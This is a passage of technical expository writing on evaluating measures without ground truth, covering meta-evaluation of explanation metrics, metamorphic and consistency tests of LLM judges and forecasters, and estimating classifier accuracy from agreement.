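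Faithfulness Correlation had the opposite problem. With three explanation methods, a metric that ranked them at random would keep a method in the same place a third of the time, and Faithfulness Correlation did so 34% of the time. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with six methods, the figure was 19%, compared with 17% by chance. This may be partly because the metric samples groups of pixels at random, so its scores vary even without any perturbation. This is a useful finding about reliability, and it required no true explanations. Anyone who uses the metric to choose an explanation for a single image should first check how much the choice changes when they run it again.

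### Average p-values near one half

The intra-consistency component is harder to defend because a metric with continuous scores that behaves exactly as it should will get about 0.5 for it, not 1. If a minor perturbation moves the metric's scores up or down at random, with no tendency in either direction, the test's assumption of no systematic change is true. The p-values are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average is 0.5. Even if the metric's other three components were perfect, its meta-consistency would be only 3.5/4, or 0.875.

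The ImageNet results fit this explanation. Ten metrics and two tests give 20 values, which average 0.50, and fifteen of them lie between 0.45 and 0.59. Pointing-Game is well above 0.5, probably because its score can only be 0 or 1 and a minor perturbation usually leaves it unchanged, so there is almost nothing to compare.

The component also ignores the size of the changes. Suppose that one metric's scores fall by 0.0001 on every image, while another's rise or fall at random by as much as 0.3. The first metric's p-value is close to 0 because its scores all move in the same direction, while the second's averages 0.5. MetaQuantus would therefore give the second metric the better mark for resilience, although the first is far more stable. Using more images would worsen the problem, because smaller shifts are detectable in a larger sample. This may be why Complexity scored only 0.20. If noise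 makes nearly every map slightly less concentrated, the scores shift consistently but the rankings stay the same.

Averaging the components makes the overall score misleading. Hedström and colleagues checked their procedure with a deliberately useless metric that returned the same scores whatever the image, network or explanation. As they had predicted, it got the maximum score for resilience and zero for reactivity, and they point out that such a metric always fails at least one half of the procedure. Yet its average of 0.50 is higher than Faithfulness Correlation's 0.48. On MNIST, Pointing-Game had the same four component scores as the useless metric in one of the two tests.

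Their second useless metric drew random scores from different ranges before and after a perturbation, so it failed the resilience tests. They did not try a metric that draws random scores from the same range every time. With three explanation methods, such a metric would be expected to get 0.50, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.50, an average of 0.46. Faithfulness Correlation's ImageNet results are hardly distinguishable from these. Faithfulness Correlation did better on MNIST, where its scores changed consistently after disruption.

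Later researchers have used MetaQuantus without changing these components. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses it to judge explanation metrics for satellite and aerial images, and warns that it takes a lot of computing. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) proposes a way to transform existing metrics and reports higher meta-consistency as evidence that the transformed versions are more reliable. The gain was most notable for Pixel-Flipping, in the share of scores that got worse after disruption. The combined score alone does not show that the improvement was in reactivity rather than repeatability, so users of the procedure should report all four components next to the values expected by chance.

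*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) introduces an index that is close to 1 when an explanation hardly changes under small, realistic disturbances. A high score does not show that an explanation is accurate, because a method that returned the same map for every image would also score perfectly.

### Whether disruption should lower the score

Resilience to small disturbances is a form of reliability, but reactivity is not, because it concerns what the scores should respond to. Hedström and colleagues justify reactivity by imagining an ideal metric that measures an explanation's true quality. They assume that the original explanation is about as good as the explanation method can produce, so a disruptive perturbation can only lower its quality, and the ideal metric's score should fall. They accept that the assumption may fail in practice and do not expect any metric to satisfy it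 completely.

For faithfulness, the assumption can fail even in theory. A perfect explanation method would always return the true map of the network it is applied to. Scrambling the network's weights would change the map, but the new map would be as faithful to the scrambled network as the old one was to the original. A perfectly valid metric would therefore give both maps the top score. MetaQuantus would then record no reaction to the disruption, and both reactivity components would be zero.

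Complexity raises a similar doubt. Its scores changed after disruption (its disruptive intra-consistency was 0.88), but by the stated rule, most of the disrupted maps must have scored at least as well as before. The metric is meant to measure how concentrated a map is, and a network with damaged weights may well have concentrated maps. Its low reactivity is a fault only if Complexity is supposed to measure more than concentration.

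For other metrics, the expectation is reasonable and the test is informative. Noise that hides an object should scatter the relevance across the image and move the top pixel off the object, so the Pointing-Game score should get worse. It usually did not. Hedström and colleagues suspect that the boxes were too large, since a box that covers much of the image will often contain the top pixel by chance. The boxes cover about 35% of the image in MNIST and 25% in a version with digits pasted onto photographs. In one of the tests, the share of scores that got worse rose from 11% on the first dataset to 53% on the second.

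That result is evidence about validity because it comes from checking a prediction, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. Even without ground truth, researchers can discover that a metric fails to respond to something it should. The strength of such evidence depends on the prediction, as it does in the paired tests of stability and sensitivity that evaluators apply to LLM judges. Hedström and colleagues warn that reliability does not imply validity, but their combined score mixes evidence about both.

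Some later work avoids the assumption by testing metrics of a property that is easier to check. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) examines two metrics of how stable an explanation is. It adds random noise to make explanations and predictions unstable, then checks whether the metrics detect the instability. The experimenters know the correct answer because they created the instability, which they could not do so easily with faithfulness. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) extends sanity checks to metrics for another kind of explanation, short texts that describe what a single neuron in a network responds to. Researchers in that field also use different metrics, often without theoretical justification.

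### Conflicting metrics with no random error

When two metrics of faithfulness disagree, at least one might be unreliable, or they might measure different things. The disagreement that Tomsett and colleagues found cannot be mainly random error, because AOPC gives the same score every time for the same saliency map, image and network when pixels are replaced with the average colour. For this reason, they did not assess test-retest reliability.

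Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, distinguish three possible sources of disagreement. People may have rival concepts of faithfulness. They may share a concept but specify it differently for a particular use. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but use procedures that make different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the second source best explains the differences between published criteria.

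They construct a small example in which error is impossible. A model has four features and an output of 20. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance to the features, and three published criteria judge them:

- *Infidelity* is the average squared difference between a feature's stated importance and the actual fall when that feature is removed. Lower is better.
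- *Sufficiency* is the fall in output when only the two top-ranked features remain. Lower is better.
- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in output when those two features are removed. Higher is better.

| Explanation | Importance of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

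Each criterion ranks a different explanation first. Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it ranks last on the other two criteria. Features 1 and 2 have the largest effects when removed separately, yet on their own they produce an output of only 1. All nine scores are exact and would be the same on every repetition, so a reliability study would not reveal a problem with any of the three criteria.

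The criteria disagree because an explanation's importance values can be read as predictions of what each removal would do, as a list of features that are enough to produce the output, or as a list of features that the output depends on. Faithfulness requires the explanation to be accurate, but no one can check its accuracy without first deciding what it means. Shanklin and colleagues break this decision into three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. They show that eight existing criteria fit this scheme.

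The argument is weaker against rival concepts than against random error. Shanklin and colleagues consider only criteria that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, so it is unsurprising that all eight share one idea of accuracy. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation would reject all of them. The line between a specification and an error is also not always clear. Replacing a pixel with the average colour instead of a random one might be part of what evaluators want to know about, or only a technical choice, and Shanklin and colleagues do not settle which. The question matters in practice, because scores from the two methods correlated at between 0.57 and 0.77 in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

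Hedström and colleagues compared the metrics' four components to try to find out which metrics share a target. Metrics from the same category, such as faithfulness or complexity, tended to have more similar profiles than metrics from different categories, although the results varied widely. They present this method as an improvement on correlating the scores themselves. But similar profiles are weak evidence of a shared target, because two metrics can be equally stable and reactive and still rank every pair of maps in opposite orders, just as examinations in French and physics can have the same reliability.

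For Shanklin and colleagues, the purpose of the explanation settles the choice. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the gap between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the factors. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley method gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet an applicant who fixed only the credit history, or only the credit use, would remove all 4 points of the joint effect, compared with 3 points for the late payments and 2.5 for the inquiries. The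 notice would therefore give an applicant whose credit use the lender had recorded wrongly no reason to check it.

Dividing up the joint effect makes sense if the notice is meant to show each factor's share of responsibility, but not if it is meant to help people find errors. Measuring individual effects, however, would blame neither of two faults if either is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing.

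Explanation metrics can be inaccurate as well as differ in their targets. When evaluators paint over pixels, they create images unlike any the network has been trained on, and its output may fall because the image looks strange. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, note that an explanation method could score well on a deletion metric without being faithful, by selecting pixels whose removal creates the oddest images. They propose that everyone who introduces an explanation metric publish a standard card with its target, its assumptions, evidence of its stability and sensitivity, and known ways to cheat it. The card would also state which metric should take priority when two conflict. In their example, a safety auditor needs to know which features the network cannot do without, so a metric based on deleting features should outweigh one based on restoring them.

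*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends a simpler approach, using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. This is safer than relying on one metric, but averaging the results would be a mistake if the metrics measure different properties. In the example with four features, an average over the three criteria would depend mainly on how the evaluator scaled them.

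## Tests based on how answers should change or fit together

It is hard to check whether a program has found the shortest route between two towns, A and B, because the tester would have to compare that route with every alternative. But if every road is the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives two different distances, the tester knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing the correct distance.

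Software engineers call a mechanism for deciding whether a program's output is correct a test oracle. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) describes the lack of oracles as one of the most significant challenges in software testing. To work around this problem, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed deriving new inputs from old ones so that the tester knows how the outputs should be related, even without knowing any correct output. In one of their examples, the tester reverses the route. In another, the tester picks a town on the reported route and checks that the distance from the start to the town plus the distance from the town to the destination equals the total distance.

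Such a test can find a fault even when the first answer was right. Chen, Cheung and Yiu describe a faulty program that correctly solves a set of three equations but fails to find the solution when the tester lists the same equations in a different order.

Each relation detects some errors and misses others. A program that adds 1 km to every distance passes the reversal test but fails the addition test, because the two shorter journeys together include the extra kilometre twice and the full journey includes it only once. A program that doubles every distance passes both tests.

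The shopkeeper from the earlier example could find scale A's bias by weighing two bags separately and then together. Repeated readings of one bag cannot separate its weight from the bias, but the weights of two bags must add up to their combined weight. Two 500 g bags read about 530 g each and, if the bias is the same at both weights, about 1,030 g together. The separate readings add up to 1,060 g, and the 30 g difference is the bias. However, a scale that read 6% too high at every weight would pass this test, because it would show 530 g for each bag and 1,060 g for both together.

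### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, applied this idea to LLM judges. (A different Chen co-wrote *Metamorphic Testing*.) Their judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Reordering the sentence should not change the verdict. Changing "this basin" to "all basins" should, and so should replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves". They define two quantities:

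- *S*, or invariance, is the share of edits that should not change the verdict after which it stays the same.
- *R*, or sensitivity, is the share of edits that should change the verdict after which it does change.

MetaQuantus similarly pairs resilience with reactivity, but it assumes that a disruptive change makes an explanation worse. Chen and colleagues had people decide which edits mattered, because using a language model would have meant testing models against models. Three annotators read 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and any two of them agreed on 85% of the pairs on average. A majority judged that 246 of the 288 edits that were supposed to matter did.

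Chen and colleagues kept only 96 of the 190 edits that were meant to be harmless. They dropped two kinds that made sentences longer because the annotators disagreed about them too often. Some of the early padding, such as "as is well known", had added a claim. A tester who assumes padding is harmless may therefore mark a judge wrong for responding to a real change.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges across four domains. They asked each judge for a grade and set the cutoff for turning grades into verdicts so that *S* was at least 0.90 for every judge. *S* averaged 0.945 and *R* averaged 0.319. The high invariance partly results from the choice of cutoff, so the main finding is the low sensitivity at that level of invariance.

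The judges changed their verdicts about six times as often after edits that mattered (31.9%) as after edits that did not (5.5%), so they were not responding at random. But they missed about two-thirds of the edits that mattered. If the annotators were right and the only possible verdicts are "goes too far" and "does not", each miss means that one of the two verdicts is wrong, so at least 34% of the verdicts on those pairs were wrong. Judges noticed a stronger quantifier, such as "all" instead of "some", 44.5% of the time, but noticed the removal of a hedge such as "may" only 21.0%of the time.

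Ranking these judges by repeatability would have been misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity (0.561) but the lowest agreement with its own grades on regrading (0.41), while Llama 4 Scout had the lowest sensitivity (0.093) and an agreement of 0.97.

### Why neither quantity limits the other

Chen and colleagues prove that *S* and *R* can take any pair of values *s* and *r* between 0 and 1. Their example is a judge that keeps its verdict with probability *s* after an edit that should not matter, and changes its verdict with probability *r* after an edit that should. These rules apply to different pairs of texts, so neither affects the other, and the judge has *S* = *s* and *R* = *r*.

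This judge is artificial because it would have to know which edits matter. The proof shows that *S* alone does not determine *R*, but the two may still be related among real judges. For example, a cutoff that makes verdicts change less often tends to raise *S* and lower *R*.

The proof is compatible with the square-root ceiling because the two concern different quantities. The ceiling relates the repeatability of scores for the same items to the correlation of those scores with the target. *S* compares verdicts on two different texts, and *R* is a rate of change, not a correlation. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, but its verdicts have no variance, so its reliability coefficient and its correlation with any other variable are undefined.

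A measure may agree with a public benchmark despite low sensitivity, because some labels can be guessed without reading for meaning. Chen and colleagues report that predictors using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in four public sets, where random guessing would get 50%. They give this range for five sets, but the fifth has ratings of single answers and no pairs to compare. In RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer is correct for 59.7% of pairs.

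Surface features cannot explain all the agreement between judges and benchmarks. The judges that Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested all matched at least 83% of RewardBench's labels, far more than the surface predictor's 62%. The labels may also legitimately reflect length, since people may like longer answers. The surface predictor did best, at 67%, on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes.

### Two identical answers

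A judge that compares two identical answers should declare a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the current that a light sensor produces in darkness. They gave two judges 102 identical pairs under neutral and strict instructions. They also asked the judges to choose between each answer and one that was worse according to the benchmark's labels, and counted ties as failures. A judge passed this second test only if the lower confidence limit on its success rate was at least 75%.

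| Judge and instructions | Preferences between identical answers | Better answer chosen | Lower limit | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% | pass |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% | fail |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | pass |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% | fail |

All four combinations had perfect results on identical answers, but two failed to choose the better answer often enough, one of them narrowly. A judge that always declared a tie would also have perfect results on identical answers, but it would never choose the better answer. In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, strict instructions reduced the share of verdicts that favored one of two equally good answers from 25.8% to zero. They also led the model to declare more ties when one answer was slightly better, so its success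 at detecting the difference fell from 94% to 50%.

The result also depends on what the identical answers contain. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but preferred one answer in all 80 pairs that were empty or contained only spaces. From the combined failure rate of 67%, a reader would wrongly conclude that the model often prefers one of two identical ordinary answers, when the fault is in how the system handles blank input.

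### Checking systems that are better than people

Human experts cannot provide the correct answers needed to test a system that is better than they are. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing such systems with rules about how the true answers for related inputs must be related. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

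They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it. The two ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of 400,000 positions and by more than 0.5 in about 0.01%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, recommended a move, and then put the chance at 0% once Black had made it. Even a beginner can see that those two ratings conflict. Random sampling finds few of the worst failures, and a targeted search found up to nine times as many.

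The same method works for bail decisions, where outcomes are missing for other reasons. A longer criminal record should not help a suspect get bail. GPT-3.5-turbo broke this rule for 78 of 1,560 suspects, denying bail on the original record but granting it on a worse one.

Language models of that period were inconsistent forecasters. When Fluri and his co-authors asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and of its negation, the sum differed from 1 by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. Telling the model to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%. But the share of cases in which its answers to paraphrases of one question disagreed widely rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so the instruction did not make the model more consistent in general.

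### A sure gain from inconsistent probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives both an event and its negation a probability of 0.6. A gambler can treat these as prices and sell the forecaster two tickets for 0.6 each. One pays 1 if the event happens, and the other pays 1 if it does not. The gambler collects 1.2 and pays out 1 whatever happens, gaining 0.2. Bets that guarantee a gain like this are called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a gambler can make one if and only if the probabilities do not fit any single probability distribution.

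The Dutch book proves that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but not which. If the event's true probability is 0.6, the first forecast is right and the second is 0.2 too high. If it is 0.5, each is 0.1 too high. If it is 0.9, the first is 0.3 too low and the second is 0.5 too high. The errors add up to at least 0.2, and their sum is largest when the true probability is 0 or 1.

Even without finding the error, the forecaster can make a small improvement by changing both forecasts to 0.5. If the event happens, the squared errors of the original forecasts are 0.16 and 0.36, which total 0.52. If it doesn't happen, the two errors swap and the total is the same. After the change, each squared error is 0.25, so the total is 0.50 in either case. The forecasts are now consistent but could still be far from the truth.

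Passing this check doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything, because answering 0.5 to every question is enough to pass. A forecaster who fails by giving 0.9 for an event and 0.2 for its negation, which sum to more than 1, may know much more than one who always answers 0.5.

### How closely consistency tracked accuracy

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that they generated from news articles, all with known outcomes. The forecasters were language models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, with various prompts. The researchers measured inconsistency as the guaranteed profit from betting against a forecaster, using prices that give more weight to errors near 0 and 1. They measured accuracy with the Brier score,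 the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Low values are better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

The table shows seven of the ten checks, where *P* and *Q* are events. Each rule determines whether a forecaster who always says 0.5 would pass.

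| Check | Rule for the probabilities | Always 0.5 | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | *P* and not-*P* add up to 1 | passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | two wordings get the same number | passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | if *P* implies *Q*, *P* is no more likely than *Q* | passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "*P* and *Q*" stays within the limits set by *P* and *Q* | passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
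| But | "*P* or *Q*" equals *P* plus "*Q* but not *P*" | fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | *P* times "*Q* given *P*" equals "*P* and *Q*" | fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | the same for three events | fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten combined | | fails | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The negation check was a poor guide to accuracy, since forecasters that did better on it tended to be less accurate on the news questions. The two conditional checks had the highest correlations with accuracy on both sets of questions. A forecaster that always answered 0.5 would fail only three of the ten checks, including these two. This may partly explain why they work, because a check that a forecaster can pass without knowing anything about the questions is unlikely to show how much it knows.

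These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and they arise partly because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations for the combined consistency score were only slightly higher.

A later study with newer models found a closer relationship. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked separately about each of the 14 events that can be built from them. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.400 to a small fall, 0.383 to a small rise, and 0.817 to either, although the first two add to only 0.783.

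Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest gain a gambler could guarantee from all 14 answers, divided by the total amount staked. On this scale, the forecaster who answered 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.1. The models' averages ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. These averages had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the models' Brier scores, although the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which would affect those models' accuracy.

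GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so most of its inconsistency was not random. Repeating the same questions would not have revealed these errors, which Andrews and Sarkar found only by comparing answers to different questions. Mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the model's forecasts less consistent, while asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all the inconsistency. Differences in method may therefore explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already dealt reliably with related questions.

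More consistency checks will catch a forecaster who always says 0.5, but not every bad forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent, no matter how many related questions they are asked.

### Consistency without accuracy

Even if consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, making a forecaster more consistent may not improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy a particular consistency check. The model did better on that check, but neither its performance on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

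Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways of correcting forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. Their own method trains a smaller model to revise a group of related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each. The training rewards accuracy, penalises inconsistency and discourages large changes. In the table, negative numbers are improvements over the original forecasts.

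| Method | Brier score | Violations, probabilities that should add up to 1 | Violations, events that imply one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest change that removes all violations | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
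| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last method removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging ten runs left about half the inconsistency in place, which means much of it recurred from run to run. The second and third rows show that the gain in accuracy came mainly from the evidence in the reasoning, and hardly at all from requiring the numbers to fit together. The trained model was about as accurate without the penalty for inconsistency, though much less consistent. When the reasoning was removed instead, the model lost most of the gain in accuracy but stayed nearly as consistent.

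## Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

If several measures make their mistakes independently, researchers can calculate the accuracy of each one from how often they agree, without knowing any of the true answers. However, it is hard to tell whether the mistakes are independent.

### Three classifiers and no labels

Suppose three classifiers answer yes or no about the same large set of items, and each is as accurate when the true answer is yes as when it is no. Also assume conditional independence, which means that, given the true answer, knowing whether one classifier is wrong does not help predict whether another is.

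Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, then

agreement rate = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

This becomes simpler on a different scale. Let *b* = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection, and let *q* = 2 × agreement rate − 1. Then

*q*₁₂ = *b*₁*b*₂.

One pair of classifiers reveals only this product. If *q*₁₂ is 0.48, the two values of *b* could be 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.96 and 0.5. A third classifier adds two more products, which is enough to separate them:

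*q*₁₂ × *q*₁₃ / *q*₂₃ = (*b*₁*b*₂ × *b*₁*b*₃) / (*b*₂*b*₃) = *b*₁².

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of *q* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so *b*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Then *b*₁ is 0.8 and the first classifier's accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give accuracies of 0.8 for the second and 0.7 for the third.

A square root can also be negative. Classifiers with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree exactly as often as these three, so the user must assume that they are all better than chance. The formula also fails if one classifier is guessing, because it then divides zero by zero.

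### When two classifiers share mistakes

Suppose the true accuracies are still 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but the first two classifiers tend to fail on the same items. They are both wrong on 7.5% of the items, instead of the 2% expected if their errors were independent, and this raises their agreement rate from 74% to 85%. The third classifier's errors are still independent of theirs.

| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, 1 and 2 share mistakes |
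|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The formula treats the extra agreement as evidence of skill, so it overestimates the accuracy of the two classifiers that share mistakes and underestimates that of the independent one. When the first two agree 85% of the time, all three estimates look plausible. If they agreed 90% of the time, which is the most their accuracies allow, the first classifier's estimated accuracy would be above 100% and the user would know that something was wrong.

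Mistakes that all three classifiers share are even harder to notice. Suppose that three LLM judges are meant to identify correct answers but instead detect whether an answer sounds confident, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and independent errors. Suppose also that 80% of the confident-sounding answers are correct and 80% of the others are wrong. The judges' accuracies at identifying correct answers are then 0.74, 0.68 and 0.62, but the formula still returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Adding more judges of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because all the agreement rates would still fit the formula perfectly.

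### General methods and their assumptions

Statisticians call models of this kind latent-class models, because they treat the true answer as a class that nobody observes. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a method that can handle many raters and different error rates for different answers:

1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each rater's error rates.
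3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true answer, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

The procedure can settle on a solution that is merely better than its close neighbours. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid this with a generalisation of the three-classifier formula. They no longer assume that a classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of item. Instead they estimate its sensitivity, the share of true yeses it identifies, and its specificity, the share of true noes. Let *b* now be sensitivity + specificity − 1, and let *d* be the share of items that are truly yes minus the share that are truly no. If answers are coded as 1 and −1, the covariance of two classifiers is

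Cov(*i*, *j*) = (1 − *d*²)*b*ᵢ*b*ⱼ.

The pairwise covariances are enough to rank the classifiers, but *d* is still unknown. If 80% of the items are truly yes, *d* is 0.6, and a user who assumed an even split would estimate every *b* at 80% of its real size. Jaffe and colleagues find *d* from the joint covariance of three classifiers at a time, which requires errors to be independent in threes as well as in pairs. They also assume that most classifiers are better than chance.

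Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers apply them to two populations. Suppose test A has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, test B has 80% for both, and a disease affects half the people in one town and a fifth in another. Test A is positive for 50% of people in the first town and 26% in the second, a difference of 24 points. Test B is positive for 50% and 32%, a difference of 18 points. The ratio of these differences is 4 to 3, the same as the ratio of the tests' values of *b*, 0.8 and 0.6. Researchers get the remaining information from the rates at which the two tests agree in each town.

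Each town provides three independent numbers, because the shares of people with the four possible combinations of results must add up to 1. Two towns therefore provide six, which matches the six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two rates of disease). Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, counts four per town, but only three are independent. The rates of disease must differ between the towns, or the second town adds nothing new. The tests must also have the same error rates in both towns, which may be false if one town has milder cases.

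*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) adapts this method to streams of data and suggests checking conditional independence with a goodness-of-fit test. With two tests and two populations, that check has almost no power, because a model with six unknowns can usually fit six numbers exactly even when the errors are not independent.

Evans also describes a version for one population, which has five unknowns but only three independent numbers, so it must also rely on prior beliefs about the classifiers. In an example with 150 items, Evans reports an uncertainty of 0.013 in the share of true yeses. This cannot be right, because even someone who knew all 150 true answers would have an uncertainty of about 0.037 in the share for the wider population.

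Earth scientists use a similar method, triple collocation, for continuous quantities such as soil moisture. Ad Stoffelen introduced it in 1998 to estimate the errors in wind measurements from buoys, a satellite and a weather model. If each record is a straight-line function of the truth plus independent error, then

error variance of *X*₁ = Var(*X*₁) − Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) × Cov(*X*₁, *X*₃) / Cov(*X*₂, *X*₃).

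Suppose three records have error variances of 20, 40 and 80, and the covariance between each pair is 80. The first record's variance is 100, and the formula correctly gives its error variance as 100 − 80 × 80/80 = 20. If the first two records share errors that raise their covariance to 90, the estimated error variances become 10, 30 and 89. Again, the pair looks more accurate than it is, and the independent record looks less accurate. Like a reliability coefficient, the method cannot detect a constant bias.

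Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, add logical rules to the evidence from agreement. Their main example is a system that sorts noun phrases into categories. No phrase can be both a city and an animal, so if a phrase gets both labels, at least one is wrong. They tested six classifiers on seven mutually exclusive categories. For each category, they added up the errors in the six estimated error rates. The total averaged 0.152, or about 2.5 percentage points per classifier, compared with 0.229 for the next best method. The rules cannot expose a mistake that all the classifiers share if it breaks no rule, such as calling a mythical town a city.

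The same experiments show how much the error of these methods can vary between datasets. On a set of noun phrases without logical rules, Dawid and Skene's method had a total error of 0.071, compared with 0.005 for treating the majority vote as correct. On brain scans, Dawid and Skene's method had the lower total error, 0.044 compared with 0.057 for the majority vote.

| Method | What it requires | Main assumptions |
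|---|---|---|
| Three-classifier formula | three classifiers | independent errors, equal accuracy on both classes, all better than chance |
| Dawid and Skene | several raters | independent errors, a good starting guess |
| Hui and Walter | two tests and two populations | independent errors, the same error rates in both populations, different rates of disease |
| Jaffe and colleagues | three or more classifiers | errors independent in threes, most classifiers better than chance |
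| Triple collocation | three continuous records | independent errors, a straight-line relation to the truth |
| Platanios and colleagues | several classifiers and related categories | correct rules, and mistakes that break them or divide the classifiers |

### Disagreement between training runs

Another result does not assume that errors are independent. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks on the same images, changing only random details such as the starting weights or the order of the images, and counted how often the two networks disagreed on new images. If each network is wrong on a third of the new images, the disagreement rate could be anything from zero to two thirds. In practice, it was close to the error rate.

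| What differed between runs | Error on new images | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

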